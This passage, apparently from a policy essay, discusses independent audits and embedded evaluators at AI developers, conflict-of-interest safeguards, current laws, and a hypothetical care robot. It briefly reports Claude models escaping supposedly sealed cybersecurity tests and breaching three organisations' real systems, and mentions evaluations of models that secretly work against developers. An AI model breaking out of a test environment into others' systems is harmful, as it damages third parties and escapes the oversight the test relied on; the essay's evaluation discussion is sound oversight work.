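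Outside reviewers can find new flaws even with limited access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which two outside researchers found several, though they published only a broad summary of their 61-page report. An outside review can also change what a developer says about itself. After reviewing part of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expected the company to revise the public version.

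An auditor that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it has audited. It would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company. It doesn't propose excluding everyone with a financial tie, because that could leave too few qualified auditors.

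A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company they assess, should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture shows why rules like this matter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group.

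Testing can itself do harm. Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, then got into other organisations' real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) counts three organisations and describes the tests as misconfigured. Each additional team that sets up a test environment could make the same kind of mistake.

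The same could happen with ALMI. An outside team that stages 3,000 falls has to make sure that the robot can't reach the real emergency service, or the robot may draw ambulances away from people who need them. The team also has to restore the connection afterwards, because a robot whose emergency calls still went to a test server would appear to obey the fall rule without getting help to anyone who fell.

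### What the law requires and what companies have promised

Few current rules for the largest AI developers would make anyone look for faults like ALMI's. California's SB 53 requires those developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach did not qualify. Goyal and colleagues also note that recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union require audits or related assessments, and that some proposed federal laws would require audits of leading AI companies. New York City's law comes closest to covering ethical behaviour because it requires bias audits, but it applies only to automated hiring tools.

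Most recent steps toward independent evaluation have been voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

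Anthropic began in October by giving this access to METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Its other evaluators have less access so far, and those at the lowest of its three access levels need approval to publish.

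OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, on terms that critics consider much weaker than it pledged in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are credible, but agrees the programme falls short of the pledge.

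The case for access this deep is reasonable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument also applies to ethical modules, because a team that sees only the finished robot can't tell which exceptions the drafters considered and rejected.

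The evaluators are mostly looking for other dangers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns models that secretly work against their developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four assessors' work covers that danger, how models are monitored, how they behave during training, and gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model does as it should). At Anthropic, one evaluator is reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons, and Accenture's AI business will assess, among other things, whether models behave as intended.

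This last kind of work overlaps with ethics, because a model that deceives its user or ignores a refusal may fail such a test. But the work starts from the developer's intentions. None of these arrangements involves asking patients, relatives or nurses whether a refusal should stop a robot from calling for help, so a company that builds a care robot on one of these models would have to organise that consultation itself.
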